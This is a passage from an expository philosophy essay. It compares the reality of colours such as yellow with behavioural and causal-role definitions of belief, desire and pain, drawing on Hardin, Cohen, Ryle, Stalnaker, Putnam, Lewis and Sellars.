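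The definition also uses the word "yellow" to explain yellow. Byrne and Hilbert think this is harmless if the claim is only about which property yellow is. The definition would be useless for teaching the word to someone who had never seen colours. David Lewis proposed to avoid this circularity by defining red and the experience of red together. Using the powers view in the lemon comparison raises a further difficulty, because looking yellow to someone is a mental matter. A behaviourist who explains yellow this way still has to define "looks yellow" by behaviour, and can hardly cite the definition of yellow as a model for this.

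### Denying that anything is coloured

In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo wrote that tastes, odours and colours are "no more than mere names" as far as the object is concerned. He thought these qualities exist only in consciousness and would disappear if there were no living creatures. On this view, lemons themselves are neither yellow nor sour.

Hardin argues more carefully, by ruling out the alternatives. He says colours are not reflectances, because reflectances have the wrong structure. Nor are they powers, because there is no principled way to say who counts as a normal observer or what counts as normal conditions. Sunlight is the usual choice of conditions, but nobody can see the colours of stars or glowing fish in sunlight. In 1984 Hardin still thought that anyone unwilling to give up coloured objects should adopt the powers view, "warts and all". By 1988, according to Levine's *Physicalism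 and objective colour* (1998), he held that there are chromatic experiences but no coloured objects.

Galileo, and later Hayek, held that yellow exists in the mind rather than in lemons. Byrne and Hilbert think the most defensible way to deny that lemons are yellow is to say that nothing is yellow, in the mind or outside it. This makes the denial less useful to critics of behaviourism, who hoped to show that yellow could still exist in the mind even if lemons lack it, and that wanting has no such alternative.

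Denying that objects have colour may also lead to denying much else. George Berkeley argued that the considerations against objects having colour also count against their having shape and motion. If an explanation in terms of particles implies that yellow does not exist, it may also imply that lemons do not exist. A defender of behavioural definitions could then reply that beliefs and desires have the same status as lemons.

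### Observers who disagree about pure green

All of this matters more because people with normal vision don't all see the same shades. Researchers can measure the differences by letting each person adjust the wavelength of a light until it looks, say, green with no trace of yellow or blue. Byrne and Hilbert report a 1968 study by Leo Hurvich and colleagues in which 50 people's settings for pure green ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. That is a wide spread, because a light only 15 nanometres from a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. According to Hardin, each person picks almost exactly the same wavelength every time, so the spread isn't due to carelessness.

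The settings for pure yellow vary as well. Cohen (2009), in *The Red and the Real*, notes that people differ over all four pure colours, and over green the most. The differences have ordinary physical causes. People have different amounts of yellow pigment in the lens and retina, and the lens yellows with age. Cones differ too. A 1992 study of colour matching in 50 men found two broad groups and traced them to two versions of the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in L-cones. The two pigments differ by about 5 nanometres in the wavelength they absorb best.

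Hardin turned these differences into a puzzle. You and a colleague look at the same painted chips under the same light, and you each pick a different one as pure green. Both of you pass every standard test of colour vision, so it would be arbitrary to say that you are right and your colleague is wrong. But if your chip is pure green, it can't also be slightly bluish, which is how it looks to your colleague. Hardin takes this as a reason to think that neither chip is pure green. If nothing is pure green, the same reasoning seems to apply to other shades, and eventually it implies that lemons are not yellow.

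Byrne and Hilbert accept without alarm that many people must be wrong about the exact shades of things. Many people also misjudge whether a surface directly faces them, because their two eyes form images of slightly different sizes, yet the surfaces still have orientations. One of the chips may be pure green even if nobody can ever find out which. They compare this to a murder case in which detectives know that somebody killed Professor Plum but lack good evidence against any particular suspect.

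Cohen thinks the comparison with murder assumes what it should prove. When detectives find a man dead with a knife in his back, they can infer from all they know about people that there was a killer. No one has a comparable reason to think that one of the chips must be the pure green one, and people have searched for several hundred years for a standard to decide such cases without finding one.

Philosophers who take colours to be powers especially need such a standard, since they define colours by how things look to typical people. The best-known candidate is the 1931 Standard Observer of the International Commission on Illumination, which averages the results of two experiments. It is very useful for industry, but Cohen cites an estimate that as many as 90 per cent of people differ from it significantly. Letting the majority set the standard works no better. The chemical phenol reportedly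 tastes bitter to about 70 per cent of people and of nothing to the rest. If the majority decided, breeding enough people who cannot taste phenol would stop it from being bitter, even though the phenol itself would be unchanged.

Cohen himself argues that both of you are right. He thinks colours are relations between objects, perceivers and viewing conditions, so a chip can be pure green for you and bluish green for your colleague, just as a woman can be a sister to one person and a stranger to another. He supports this with many other cases in which the same thing looks different. A grey square looks darker on a light background than on a dark one, and he finds no reason to say that one background shows its true colour and the other doesn't. Looking through a tube that hides the background doesn't solve the problem, because brown things look orange or yellow through the tube, so nothing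 would be brown if the tube showed true colours. Pigeons compare more types of cone than people do and can see differences between surfaces that match for humans. On Cohen's view, pigeons and people can both be right about the colours of a lemon.

Critics say this view leaves no room for mistakes. If a visitor walks round an art gallery in tinted glasses, most people would say he sees the colours wrongly, but on Cohen's view he seems to be correctly seeing the colours that the paintings have for someone in tinted glasses. Cohen rejects the objection, and it isn't decisive, because the visitor can still be wrong about what colours the paintings have for everyone else. A friend who told him to take the glasses off would probably mean that he was wrong in this way. But Cohen has to say that people who argue about the colour of a dress often don't disagree, even though most of them think they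 do.

Cohen disagrees with Byrne and Hilbert partly about which familiar kind of disagreement is most like disagreement about colour. Byrne and Hilbert imagine intelligent thermometers that disagree about whether it is 69, 70 or 71 degrees. At most one is right, even if none can tell which. In *Color, variation, and the appeal to essences*, Cohen (2007) answers with people who disagree about whether a joke is funny, where it would be odd to insist that there is a hidden fact. Cohen chooses between the two comparisons by looking at what people infer. Nobody expects red things to behave alike just because they are red, but long before anyone knew what temperature was, people expected things at the same temperature to behave alike, for instance in whether they would melt ice. This suggests that they already took temperature to have a hidden nature.

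This gives some support to the idea that there is no hidden fact about which chip is pure green, but it is much weaker evidence against lemons being yellow. People with normal vision hardly ever disagree about whether a ripe lemon is yellow. Hardin himself remarks that ordinary colour words stay stable because they are crude, which is a good reason not to follow him in extending his conclusion about chips to lemons. A word can lack a precise boundary and still clearly apply to some things, just as two people can agree that there is a hill without agreeing exactly where it begins.

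Someone who thinks that lemons are yellow can therefore answer the argument from disagreement without first deciding between Byrne and Hilbert's view and Cohen's. Physics still doesn't supply the answer. Hardin knows as much about cones and reflectance as his opponents do, and no measurement of a lemon would change his mind. They disagree about how closely a property must match the ordinary idea of yellow to be yellow. Johnston thinks that some beliefs about colour are so central that nothing could count as a colour if they were false. A physical account of colour describes how lemons affect light and how that light affects eyes, but whether any of that amounts to being yellow depends on what the word "yellow" means.

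## Defining belief and desire by dispositions to behave

Like Johnston, the philosophers who defined mental words by behaviour started from what words mean. They asked what someone claims when they say that Paul has a toothache or that Ann thinks it will rain. Between the 1930s and the 1980s, their answers changed from a list of tests to definitions of belief and desire that each mention the other.

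### Hempel's thermometer

In a 1935 essay, the German philosopher Carl Hempel held that to give the temperature as 23.4 degrees is only to say that certain tests come out a certain way: the mercury in a thermometer stands level with the 23.4 mark, and other instruments agree. He treated "Paul has a toothache" in the same way, as an abbreviation of a list of tests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from his list, in which Paul weeps, makes certain kinds of gestures and, when asked what the matter is, utters the words "I have a toothache".

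In the terms used here, Hempel was proposing a reduction. He was not denying that Paul has a toothache, any more than he was denying that rooms have temperatures. *Methodology* (2000), a summary of several of his essays, calls the proposal a version of the identity theory, the view that mental states are physical states. Hempel thought logic guarantees that "Otto has a toothache" is equivalent to some physical sentence, and that it takes research to find out which one. The physical sentence need not be about weeping. *On Psychological Terms That Appeal to the Mental* (Moore, 2001) points out that logical behaviourists, as philosophers call Hempel and his allies, also let mental words refer to bodily states that go with the behaviour.

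No list of behaviours seems to work. Paul might say "I have a toothache" because he is lying or acting in a play, so the list must include the word "sincerely", which is a mental word. Behaviour is also hard to describe in purely physical terms. D. W. Hamlyn complained in 1953 that no fixed series of movements makes up posting a letter, because people do it in countless ways and others have learned to recognise them all as the same action.

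The thermometer is also a worse model than it seems, because people throw away a thermometer whose reading differs from all the others. That would make no sense if its reading were part of what "temperature" meant. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam makes a similar point about length, Bridgman's own example, in his 1961 talk *Brains and Behaviour*. He says many physicists think that length can be measured in endlessly many ways, none of which defines it. Hempel's proposal rested on the principle that a sentence means no more than the tests that would show it to be true. He and Rudolf Carnap later gave up that principle and the definitions based on it.

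### Carnap's burnt match

In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) had already found a problem with defining words much simpler than "toothache". Suppose "soluble" is defined by saying that a thing is soluble if, whenever it is in water, it dissolves. Carnap's example is a wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water. The definition counts the match as soluble, although wood isn't soluble. This is because, in the logic he was using, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. The match was never in water, so "if the match is in water, it dissolves" is true at every moment of its existence.

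He therefore gave up on a full definition and offered a conditional one:

If a thing is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves.

This gives the right answer for a sugar lump dropped into tea and for a pebble at the bottom of a pond. It gives no answer for the match, because nobody tested it. Calling the match insoluble requires further information, such as whether other pieces of wood dissolved when tested.

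Carnap called this a "reduction sentence", but he meant something weaker than reduction in the sense used here. He was connecting one word to others without claiming that they could always replace it. A full definition of "soluble" can replace the word wherever it appears, but a conditional definition usually can't, because it doesn't cover untested things, such as a match that was never put in water. A scientist who accepts Carnap's sentence therefore still has to use the word "soluble", and isn't denying solubility by accepting it.

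A similar sentence for Rex the dog might be "If someone offers Rex water, then he wants water if and only if he drinks." This leaves open whether Rex wants water while he is asleep. It also wrongly implies that he doesn't want water if he is thirsty but refuses the bowl he is offered because he thinks it smells of medicine.

### Ryle's many kinds of exercise

The obvious way to deal with the match is to ask what *would* have happened if someone had put it in water. Ryle relied on conditionals of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and he had no interest in translating anything into physics. He also thought that mental dispositions, unlike solubility, can be exercised in many ways. Sugar's solubility is exercised only when it dissolves, but someone who believes that the ice is thin will skate warily, warn other skaters, object when anyone calls it safe and draw conclusions from its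 being thin. W. V. Quine later described a belief as a bundle of dispositions, perhaps to accept a bet, book a passage or tidy up the front room.

In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Daniel Dennett compares defining belief and desire in this way to describing a bank balance. A statement showing £500 means that the bank is disposed to honour cheques up to a certain amount, hand over cash from its machines and do many other things in various conditions. How the bank keeps track of this is a question for its technicians. The statement does not describe a pile of notes in a vault, but nobody would say that the customer has no money because there is no pile.

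*Descartes' myth*, the first chapter of Ryle's book, attacks what he calls the official theory of the mind, which he traces mainly to Descartes. On that theory, words like "believes" report private inner events. Ryle thought there were no such events, but he did not conclude that nobody believes anything. He thought asking whether there are minds or only bodies was like asking whether a woman bought a left glove and a right glove or a pair of gloves. The pair is real, but it isn't a third thing in addition to the two gloves.

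Ryle's view of belief was less behavioural than is often thought. His list of the dispositions involved in believing that ice is thin includes telling oneself that it is thin and imagining possible disasters, which other people cannot observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he foresaw that readers would take him for a behaviourist anyway.

Ryle's view implies that wants don't cause actions, which many people would be reluctant to accept. He held that motives are dispositions, and that dispositions can't be causes. When a stone hits a glass and breaks it, the impact is the cause, and calling the glass brittle only adds that it is the kind of thing that breaks when hit. Similarly, on this view, if Ann took her umbrella because she wanted to stay dry, the want didn't cause her to take it. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that common sense is right to treat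 such explanations as causal, and most philosophers came to agree with him. If he is right, Ryle kept wants but denied something that people ordinarily believe about them. Any definition of a mental word raises the question of how much of what people ordinarily believe it can deny before it defines something else.

### Stalnaker's pair

Robert Stalnaker stated the most careful of these definitions in 1984. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote it in full. In outline:

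- To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.
- To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

The condition about true beliefs allows for mistakes. Suppose Ann takes a long bag from the hall on her way out, thinking it holds an umbrella, when it holds a tripod. Taking the bag will not keep her dry, but it would have if she had been right about its contents, so it still counts as the act of someone who wants to stay dry.

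Stalnaker was saying what beliefs and desires are, and nothing in his definitions suggests that people lack them. One of his opponents, Timothy Schroeder, calls this sort of account the "standard theory" of desire. Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed a wider version for belief, which includes dispositions to think and feel in certain ways as well as dispositions to act. On his view, something that behaved in all the right ways but had no feelings would be a borderline case of a believer.

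Each of Stalnaker's definitions uses the word that the other defines. He did this deliberately, because philosophers knew by then that attempts to define "belief" and "desire" separately fail.

### Ann, Ben and the umbrella

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both described the problem in books published in 1957. The desire to stay dry will dispose someone to carry an umbrella only if she also believes it might rain, and the belief will have that effect only if she has the desire. So nobody can say what either state would lead her to do without assuming something about the other.

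A simple rule for umbrellas shows how bad this is. Suppose people take one whenever

probability of rain × cost of getting wet > nuisance of carrying the umbrella.

Ann gives rain a probability of 0.2, but she is wearing suede shoes, and a soaking would be as bad for her as losing £10. Ben gives rain a probability of 0.8, but would mind a soaking only as much as losing £2.50. The expected loss from going without an umbrella is therefore £2 for each of them (0.2 × £10 and 0.8 × £2.50). If carrying the umbrella is as bad as losing £1, both take it. If it is as bad as losing £3, both leave it at home. Making the umbrella lighter or heavier won't reveal the difference between them, because they will always change their minds at the same point. An observer who sees only what they do with umbrellas can never find out that Ben expects rain and Ann doesn't.

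Other choices can separate them:

| Choice | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Most they would put up with to carry an umbrella | £2 | £2 |
| Most they would pay to avoid a certain soaking from a garden sprinkler | £10 | £2.50 |
| Most they would pay for a ticket worth £10 if it rains | £2 | £8 |
| A prize if it rains, or the same prize if a coin lands heads | coin | rain |

The sprinkler measures how much they mind getting wet, because there is no uncertainty about it. Dividing £2 by that figure gives a probability of 2/10 = 0.2 for Ann and 2/2.5 = 0.8 for Ben. The ticket instead measures the probability first.

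Each of these tests relies on assumptions, though. The sprinkler test works only if Ann and Ben believe the sprinkler will hit them and dislike being soaked by it as much as by rain. The ticket test works only if they expect the seller to pay, don't mind gambling and value £10 ten times as much as £1. The coin test assumes less, but they must still want the prize, think the coin is fair and pick whichever option seems likelier to win it. They must also value the prize as much in the rain as in the dry, which they might not do if it were an ice cream. Finally, every test assumes that Ann and Ben choose what seems best to them, because someone who carries an umbrella out of habit doesn't show what they believe about the weather.

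These assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a third person, Cal, shares Ann's tastes but gives rain a probability of 0.8, as Ben does, and gets so gloomy in wet weather that everything, good or bad, matters to him only a sixteenth as much as it does on a dry day. If an option would be worth *a* to Ann in the rain and *b* in dry weather, its overall value to her is 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*. Its value to Cal is 0.8 × *a*/16 + 0.2*b*, or 0.05*a* + 0.2*b*, which is a quarter of Ann's figure. Since this holds for every option, Cal and Ann will rank their options in the same order. He will carry the same umbrellas, buy the same tickets and choose the coin, just as Ann does, although he expects rain and she doesn't.

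We could distinguish Cal from Ann by telling both that Monday will certainly be wet and Tuesday certainly dry, then asking which day they would like a treat. Cal will choose Tuesday, while Ann won't mind which day she gets. But this assumes that Cal believes the forecast and has no other reason to prefer Tuesdays. Asking him outright also relies on assumptions, because his answer is evidence of his attitude to the rain only if he understands the question and wants to tell the truth.

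Chemists face a similar problem, since a pH reading depends on both how much acid there is and what fraction of it has split into ions. They find the amount by adding alkali until all the acid is used up. But they can also explain what an amount of acid is without mentioning that fraction, whereas a behaviourist has no similar way to explain what Ann's belief about rain is without mentioning what she wants.

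Many philosophers think this refutes behavioural definitions of belief and desire. It certainly refutes definitions that take one mental word at a time, as Hempel's did. It less clearly refutes Stalnaker, who could say that the whole pattern of Ann's choices, actual and possible, settles all her beliefs and desires together. Philosophers who take this route usually end up with role definitions, which explain each mental state partly by its effects on the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a behaviourist can also accept the circle and refuse to add any requirement about what goes on inside. The behaviourist would then have to give up Hempel's hope of translating each mental sentence into a physical one. None of this casts doubt on whether Ann has beliefs, because the argument that Ann and Cal choose alike but expect different things assumes that they both expect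 something.

### People who hide pain and people who fake it

Putnam's attack on behavioural definitions begins with pain rather than belief and desire. He imagines a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. If someone asks, they say in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. They behave this way for ideological reasons, and it takes them a great effort of will.

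A behaviourist might reply that it is right to say the species feels pain because their children still cry. Putnam answers by supposing that after millions of years the children are born already sharing the adults' outlook. He then supposes that a visitor converts one adult, who starts to groan as ordinary people do and reports that the pain is no worse than before. The behaviourist now has to say that this one convert makes it right to attribute pain to the whole species, and that it would have been wrong to do so if the convert had never lived, which does seem absurd.

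Finally he imagines people who have given up even talking about pain and pretend not to know the word. They might think that they will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace the family. If such people are possible, pain can exist without any of the usual behaviour.

The natural reply is that they would scream if nothing were stopping them. This reply works for a paralysed person who wants to move, because a doctor can describe the obstacle, such as a severed spinal cord or a dose of curare, in physical terms. But Putnam's people hold back because they *want* to hide their pain and *believe* that showing it is shameful. Adding "unless they want to hide it" to the definition of pain puts a mental word back into the definition, as in the umbrella example.

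Perfect pretenders are the reverse of people who feel pain without showing it. Ned Block observes that someone with no pain but an overwhelming desire to seem to be in pain would have the same disposition to groan as someone with pain and ordinary preferences. So neither pain nor pain behaviour guarantees the other.

In *Seven anti-behaviorist cases*, Coelho replies that perfect pretence is impossible. To call a man a pretender, he says, is to predict that his behaviour won't be consistent. Someone who fakes a bad back to get out of work will stand up straight when his boss leaves the room, or admit it years later. Coelho holds that if a man acts in every way as though he is in pain, all his life and even when alone, he is in pain. If a brain scan suggested otherwise, Coelho would distrust the scan.

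This is a good account of how people catch pretenders. It is incomplete as a definition, because what matters is whether the man *thinks* that his boss has left. A man who suspects a hidden camera will go on limping in an empty room. Coelho's reply therefore needs an account of belief, which he can't get by observing how people limp. He also has to say that a lifelong pretender with a strong enough motive is impossible, though such a person seems only very unlikely.

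Another behaviourist reply is that nobody could test whether Putnam's silent sufferers were in pain, so the story makes no sense. Putnam answers that behaviour isn't the only evidence. Scientists might find waves coming from human brains that a simple code turned into English, and verify that the English matched what people were thinking. If the silent sufferers had human brains and their waves decoded as "this pain is intolerable", the reasonable conclusion would be that they were in pain. Similarly, he says, scientists know from the sun's light that it contains cadmium, though nobody has heated cadmium there. Further evidence could overturn the conclusion about pain. Putnam imagines a second kind of wave, coming only from these people, that decodes as laughter at the scientists for being fooled by the first kind.

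Putnam's science-fiction example relies on a comparison between pain and polio. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms. After finding the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Someone who defined polio by its symptoms would have to say that the word had changed its meaning, and that the doctors who had suspected a virus all along were wrong, given what the word meant at the time. Putnam thinks it more sensible to say that "polio" always meant the disease that normally caused the symptoms, whatever it turned out to be. Similarly, he thinks pains are the normal causes of groans and so, like other causes, are not made up of their effects.

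The history of polio resembles the chemistry of lemons more closely than anything in Hempel or Ryle does. In both cases, people could recognise something long before they could explain it, and researchers then looked for what was responsible. So anyone who likes the lemon comparison has some reason to side with Putnam. Pain is as real on his view as sourness is in chemistry, and he reaches that view by rejecting the behavioural definition.

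His examples are all about pain, however, and they are less of a threat to definitions of belief. Stalnaker's definitions allow for someone who keeps a forbidden faith and never lets it show, since hiding it is what would satisfy her desire to stay alive if her beliefs about the police were true. Pain is harder to define by behaviour because there seems to be more to it than its effect on what people do. Moore doubts that any behaviourist thought people who report pain are only reporting a tendency to groan, and Skinner, at least, did not think so.

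### Hacker's objection

The Oxford philosopher P. M. S. Hacker, who has written at length on Wittgenstein, has no sympathy with the idea of hidden inner events. But in *Of the Ontology of Belief* (2003) he gives ten reasons for thinking that believing something is not a disposition.

Several of Hacker's objections concern the ordinary word "disposition". In the ordinary sense, a person's dispositions are general, lasting traits such as being irritable, tactful or timid. Nobody can have a disposition to meet one particular friend off the 12.53 today, or a disposition that lasts for ten seconds, though anyone can believe for ten seconds that the friend is on the train. Hacker is right about this, but Ryle and Stalnaker were using "disposition" as a technical term that also covers the solubility of salt, so they can agree with him and keep their view.

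He therefore attacks the idea in its technical form, that believing something is a tendency or liability to act as if it were true. He argues that acting as if it will rain can only mean acting as someone who believes it will rain would act, which makes the definition circular. Some people also act as if something is true because they know it isn't. In Stalin's Russia it was prudent to behave as though Stalin were a kindly leader. And foxes act as if protein is nutritious, although it would be absurd to say they believe it.

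Stalnaker's version can handle the Russian case, because the behaviour makes sense as a way of satisfying a desire to survive, given true beliefs about informers. It can probably handle the foxes too. A fox would go on eating meat whatever anyone discovered about protein, so nothing in its behaviour depends on how nutritious protein is. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, and it is essentially Chisholm and Geach's point.

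Hacker's best argument is that "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't" is a kind of contradiction, while "I tend to act as if it's raining, but it isn't" is merely odd, and a speaker could go on to explain it. If believing were the tendency, the two sentences should be equally bad. A defender of the behavioural definition might reply that "I believe that it's raining" is usually a tentative assertion that it is raining, so it clashes with "it isn't" regardless of what belief is. That is plausible, and Hacker himself thinks this is one of the main uses of the phrase. But a defender who says this admits that the definition leaves out part of how people use the word "believe", which is awkward if the definition is meant as an analysis of ordinary language.

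He also argues that the definition gets the explanation backwards. Ann is liable to take an umbrella because she believes it will rain, he says, so her belief can't consist in that liability. This argument is less convincing. People also say that a glass is liable to break because it is fragile, yet fragility may well be nothing more than that liability.

Hacker thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for a category, such as feelings, states or dispositions, that beliefs must belong to. He would rather describe what people do with the word "believe", which includes hedging an assertion, passing on hearsay and taking a stand. He doesn't conclude that there are no beliefs, so even someone who rejects every behavioural definition of belief can accept that beliefs exist.

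### Behaviourists since Putnam

A few psychologists still defend definitions of this kind. Howard Rachlin, an American psychologist who died in 2021, called his view teleological behaviourism. He held that a mental word refers to a pattern in someone's visible behaviour over weeks or years, and that a single act belongs to a belief or a want because of its place in that pattern. He thought that minds were real but that people were wrong to look for them inside the head. On his view, seeing Ann with an umbrella once tells an observer little about her because it is a tiny part of the pattern. This helps to distinguish Ann from Ben, since their behaviour would soon differ. It helps less with Putnam's silent sufferers, who keep up the same pattern of behaviour until they die and so, on this view, never have any pain.

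Some animal researchers want something similar for practical reasons. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017) recommends "radical operationalization", which means defining mental states by behaviour and its context alone, on the grounds that we can judge what moves another creature only from its behaviour and what comes before and after it. That may be good advice for someone watching apes, but it doesn't show that the behaviour *is* the mental state. For a long time doctors could diagnose polio only from its symptoms, even though the symptoms were not the disease.

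Other followers of Skinner keep the everyday words and try to identify the behaviour behind them. Ramnerö and Törneke (2014), in *On Having a Goal*, accept that probably everyone who can speak has goals, and try to explain having one by how people learn to follow verbal rules. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* (2023) starts even closer to Skinner, by relating what shoppers buy to the rewards and punishments that follow. It reports that this approach has produced a good deal of research but cannot fully explain why people's behaviour continues or changes, so it brings back the language of beliefs and desires to do so.

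## Defining all the mental words together by their causal roles

Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire each use the other word, so they can't help someone who understands neither. A method from the philosophy of science avoids this problem by defining both words at once. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out the first half of the method in the 1920s for the new words that scientific theories introduce. Carnap developed it, and the American philosopher David Lewis completed it and applied it to the mind.

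Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the method with a detective story. The detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic, and seventeen minutes later X met Z in the billiard room and handed over a lead pipe. Nobody has heard these names before and the detective never explains them, but by the end everyone understands them, because X is whoever did everything X does in the story. If the listeners then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum.

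On this view, "belief" and "desire" get their meanings the same way "X" and "Y" did. What everyone knows about the mind, and knows that everyone else knows, takes the place of the detective's story. This shared knowledge includes what puts people into various mental states, what those states lead them to do, and small facts such as that a toothache is a kind of pain. Lewis calls these facts platitudes.

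### A three-sentence theory of umbrellas

Suppose there were only three platitudes:

1. Dark clouds in front of someone's eyes tend to cause the belief that it will rain.
2. Having suede shoes on tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief and the desire together tend to cause the person to take an umbrella.

Write *b* for the belief, *d* for the desire and an arrow for "tends to cause". The theory is then

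(clouds → *b*) and (suede → *d*) and (*b* + *d* → umbrella).

The next step is to take out the two mental names and put variables in their place:

(clouds → *x*) and (suede → *y*) and (*x* + *y* → umbrella).

This is no longer a claim about anything. It is a description with two blanks, which a given pair of states may or may not fit. Ramsey's idea was to say that some pair does fit it. With ∃ for "there is", that gives

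∃*x* ∃*y* [(clouds → *x*) and (suede → *y*) and (*x* + *y* → umbrella)].

In words, there is a state that dark clouds tend to cause and a state that suede shoes tend to cause, and the two states together tend to make people take umbrellas. Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory. The Ramsey sentence contains no mental words, but anything about clouds, shoes and umbrellas that follows from the original theory also follows from it.

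It can't tell anyone what the mental words mean, for the same reason. Carnap therefore added a second sentence, which says that if some pair of states fits the description, "belief" and "desire" name the members of such a pair. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, tightened this by requiring that exactly one pair fit, which turns it into a proper definition:

(*b*, *d*) = the one pair (*x*, *y*) such that (clouds → *x*) and (suede → *y*) and (*x* + *y* → umbrella).

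The belief is the first member of that pair and the desire is the second. The definition is no longer circular, because the right-hand side mentions only clouds, shoes, umbrellas and causing. Simultaneous equations work in the same way. Neither *x* + *y* = 10 nor *x* − *y* = 4 is enough on its own to find *x*, because each also contains *y*, but together they give *x* = 7 and *y* = 3.

Lewis also avoids some of Hempel's problems. Hempel wanted to describe Paul's toothache in physical terms, whereas Lewis allows any word that people already understood, so his definitions can mention taking an umbrella without specifying the movements involved. If a platitude contains another mental word, such as "sincerely", that word becomes one more variable. The theory doesn't need a separate variable for each of the endless things a person might believe, because Lewis treats believing as a single relation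 between people and propositions (things that can be true or false), much as temperature in degrees relates objects to numbers.

The resulting role definition differs from Ryle's kind in what the word names. Ryle takes wanting to stay dry to be a tendency to do things like taking umbrellas, whereas Lewis, who calls himself an "ex-Rylean" in *Reduction of Mind*, takes it to be whatever state produces that behaviour. Wants can therefore be causes, as Davidson said they were. Ann and Cal can also differ even though they make all the same choices, because clouds may have put Cal into a state that Ann isn't in.

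Finding out what the state is takes research, and the argument for the answer has two premises:

- The desire to stay dry is whatever state has such-and-such causes and effects.
- Brain state N has those causes and effects.
- So the desire to stay dry is brain state N.

The first premise is an analysis of a word, and the second is a discovery. Putnam's polio case and the chemistry of lemons follow the same pattern. Like Putnam, Lewis no longer defines mental words by behaviour alone.

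### "Red" and "experience of red"

Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, takes up a circle of the same kind:

- Red is the surface property that typically causes the experience of red in people looking at things that have it.
- The experience of red is the inner state that red things typically cause in people looking at them.

He thinks both sentences are true. They could even serve as premises for identifying red with a type of reflectance and the experience of red with a pattern of firing in the brain. But anyone who needed both definitions would learn almost nothing from them.

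The method that worked on the umbrella does not single out red. Replacing the two terms with variables gives a surface property *x* that typically causes an inner state *y* in people who look. Red and the experience of red fit this description, but so do green and the experience of green, and likewise for every other colour. The two sentences are like the equations *y* = 10 − *x* and *x* = 10 − *y*, which are one equation written twice. Adding more colours makes the problem worse. If there were just six colours, and the theory included all six names but nothing to distinguish them, there would be 720 ways to assign the names.

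Lewis's remedy is to add what he calls another chapter to the theory, giving examples. Red, for instance, is the colour of British post boxes. Once a few colours have examples, the theory can define others in terms of them, such as orange as a reddish yellow. The umbrella theory needed no extra chapter because the clouds and the shoes already distinguished the belief from the desire.

The examples also raise a problem, because Lewis holds that a word's meaning must be common knowledge among those who use it. Not everyone knows about pillar boxes, which are green in Ireland. He would rather use the diagonal stripe on the jumper of Essendon, an Australian football club, but rugby followers may never have seen one. Blood and leaves are better known, but he imagines a polluted future in which nobody ever sees either, graffiti covers everything, and people still talk about colours perfectly well.

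He concludes that different groups can define "red" by different examples, as long as everyone knows that the definitions agree about which things are red. If they didn't agree, football and rugby followers would keep misunderstanding each other, and people would have noticed. Each group must also mean the colour that its example *actually* has. Otherwise Essendon supporters would have to say that leaves would have been red if the club had chosen a green stripe.

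Someone could learn "yellow" as the colour of ripe lemons. They might later find out that this colour is a type of reflectance, but they could hardly find out that lemons are some other colour. They could still be wrong that lemons are yellow, if nothing is coloured. Lewis rejects that possibility because he thinks it is more certain that colours exist than that any argument against them is sound.

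His method also helps anyone who thinks that yellow is the power to look yellow, since they can use it to define "yellow" and "looks yellow" together, without having to define either first. A behaviourist can't simply adopt the method, because it treats looking yellow as an inner state with causes and effects.

### What if nothing fits?

Lewis considers the charge that a method like this gets rid of the things it defines. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* he grants that one could call it an elimination of words, since anyone who can define a word can manage without it. But he says it is "better called a vindication", because a good definition shows that there was nothing wrong with the word. Bachelors still exist when people replace the word "bachelor" with "unmarried man".

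The definition only sets out what would count as a belief. The claim that there are beliefs is in the Ramsey sentence, which could be false. If the detective's story is true of nobody, X doesn't exist. Similarly, "phlogiston" names nothing, because no substance does what chemists once thought phlogiston did when things burned.

Suppose that researchers opened some skulls and found only radio receivers, through which someone far away was controlling everyone's arms and legs. People would still take umbrellas under dark clouds, so on a simple dispositional definition they would still have beliefs and desires. On Lewis's definition they would not, because none of their own states would play the required causal roles. Critics who fear that definitions will eliminate the mind therefore have more reason to worry about Lewis's than Ryle's, since anyone can observe the tendencies to behave that Ryle's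 relies on.

Since the theory defines all the mental words at once, Lewis concludes that either most of the platitudes about the mind are true or there are no pains, beliefs or desires. Churchland could accept that and say that the platitudes may well be false, whereas Lewis expected most of them to be true. Lewis also allowed for small mistakes, though it is harder to say how large a mistake can be before a word no longer refers to anything. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and it was really 11:37, "Y" still refers to Peacock.

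### Sellars's ancestors

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars imagined someone inventing something like beliefs to explain what people do. The imagined ancestors in his story could talk about public objects and about what people do and would do, much as Ryle describes. They could also say what a spoken sentence meant and whether it was true, but they had no words for inner thoughts.

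Then a genius called Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent. A hungry man's neighbours can make sense of what he does whether he says "Here is something to eat" before eating or just eats. Jones suggests that in both cases an episode of "inner speech" is the true cause of the eating, and that it sometimes also comes out as talk. He models these episodes on spoken sentences, so they too can mean something and be about something. He adds that the likeness has limits, since inner speech involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound.

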